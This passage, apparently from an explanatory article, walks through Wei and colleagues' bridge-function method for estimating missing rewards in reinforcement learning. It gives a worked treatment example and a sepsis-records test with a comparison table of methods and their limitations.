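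An analyst who knew how likely each kind of patient was to report could fix this by weighting. On treatment A, each improved patient who reported would count as 1/0.9 patients, and each unimproved patient who reported would count as 1/0.3. This gives the correct totals of 54/0.9 = 60 improved and 12/0.3 = 40 not improved. But the analyst has to estimate those probabilities from data that lack the missing patients' outcomes.

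Wei and colleagues' method, which infers missing rewards from the following state, avoids this step with what they call a bridge function. It assigns a number to each possible following state, chosen so that the numbers average to the true reward for every reward level. Suppose every patient later has a blood test, whether or not they reported. The result is good for 80% of patients who improved and 30% of those who didn't. The bridge values x for a good result and y for a bad one must satisfy

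0.8x + 0.2y = 1 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0,

so x = 1.4 and y = −0.6. Neither number is a possible outcome for one patient, but the errors cancel across the group. Among the 34 patients missing from A, about 13.2 would have good results and 20.8 bad ones. The bridge values add up to 13.2 × 1.4 − 20.8 × 0.6 = 6, the true number who improved. For B they add up to 21, also correct. The estimates become 0.60 and 0.70, and B comes out ahead.

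The analyst can learn the 80% and 30% from patients who reported, as long as the blood test is related to reporting only through improvement. A less informative test makes the method unstable. If the result were good for 55% of improved patients and 45% of the others, the bridge values would be 5.5 for a good result and −4.5 for a bad one, and a few unusual results could distort the estimate.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward at each of ten steps was the improvement in a score for organ failure. All the rewards were known, so the researchers could hide some and compare the results with the truth. They hid low rewards more often, to imitate doctors ordering fewer tests for patients who were getting worse. The table shows the estimated value of one treatment policy.

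| Method | 20% missing | 40% missing | 60% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true rewards | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| Bridge function | 2.99 | 3.39 | 3.81 | 4.98 |
| Weighting | 4.15 | 5.58 | 7.10 | 11.91 |
| Dropping | 4.54 | 5.81 | 7.33 | 11.76 |
| Reward model | 6.22 | 9.55 | 13.17 | 20.02 |

The first row changes because the policy gives lower doses after a missing reward. The other methods overestimate the policy because the rewards still visible are too good. The reward model does worst, even though dropping uses less of the data. Wei and colleagues attribute similar results in their simulations to errors that build up as the calculation works backward through the steps. With 32 steps, the reward model's average squared error exceeded 100 million. It was more competitive in a simpler simulation where the rewards were nearly linear in the states.

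The bridge function's estimate was the closest to the true value at every level, but with 80% of the rewards missing it was still more than twice that value. The test also favored the method, because the researchers hid the rewards in a way that satisfied its assumption about the following state, and the recorded state included the organ failure score used to calculate the reward. In a real hospital, if a doctor skips the tests needed for the score, the following state will lack those results too.
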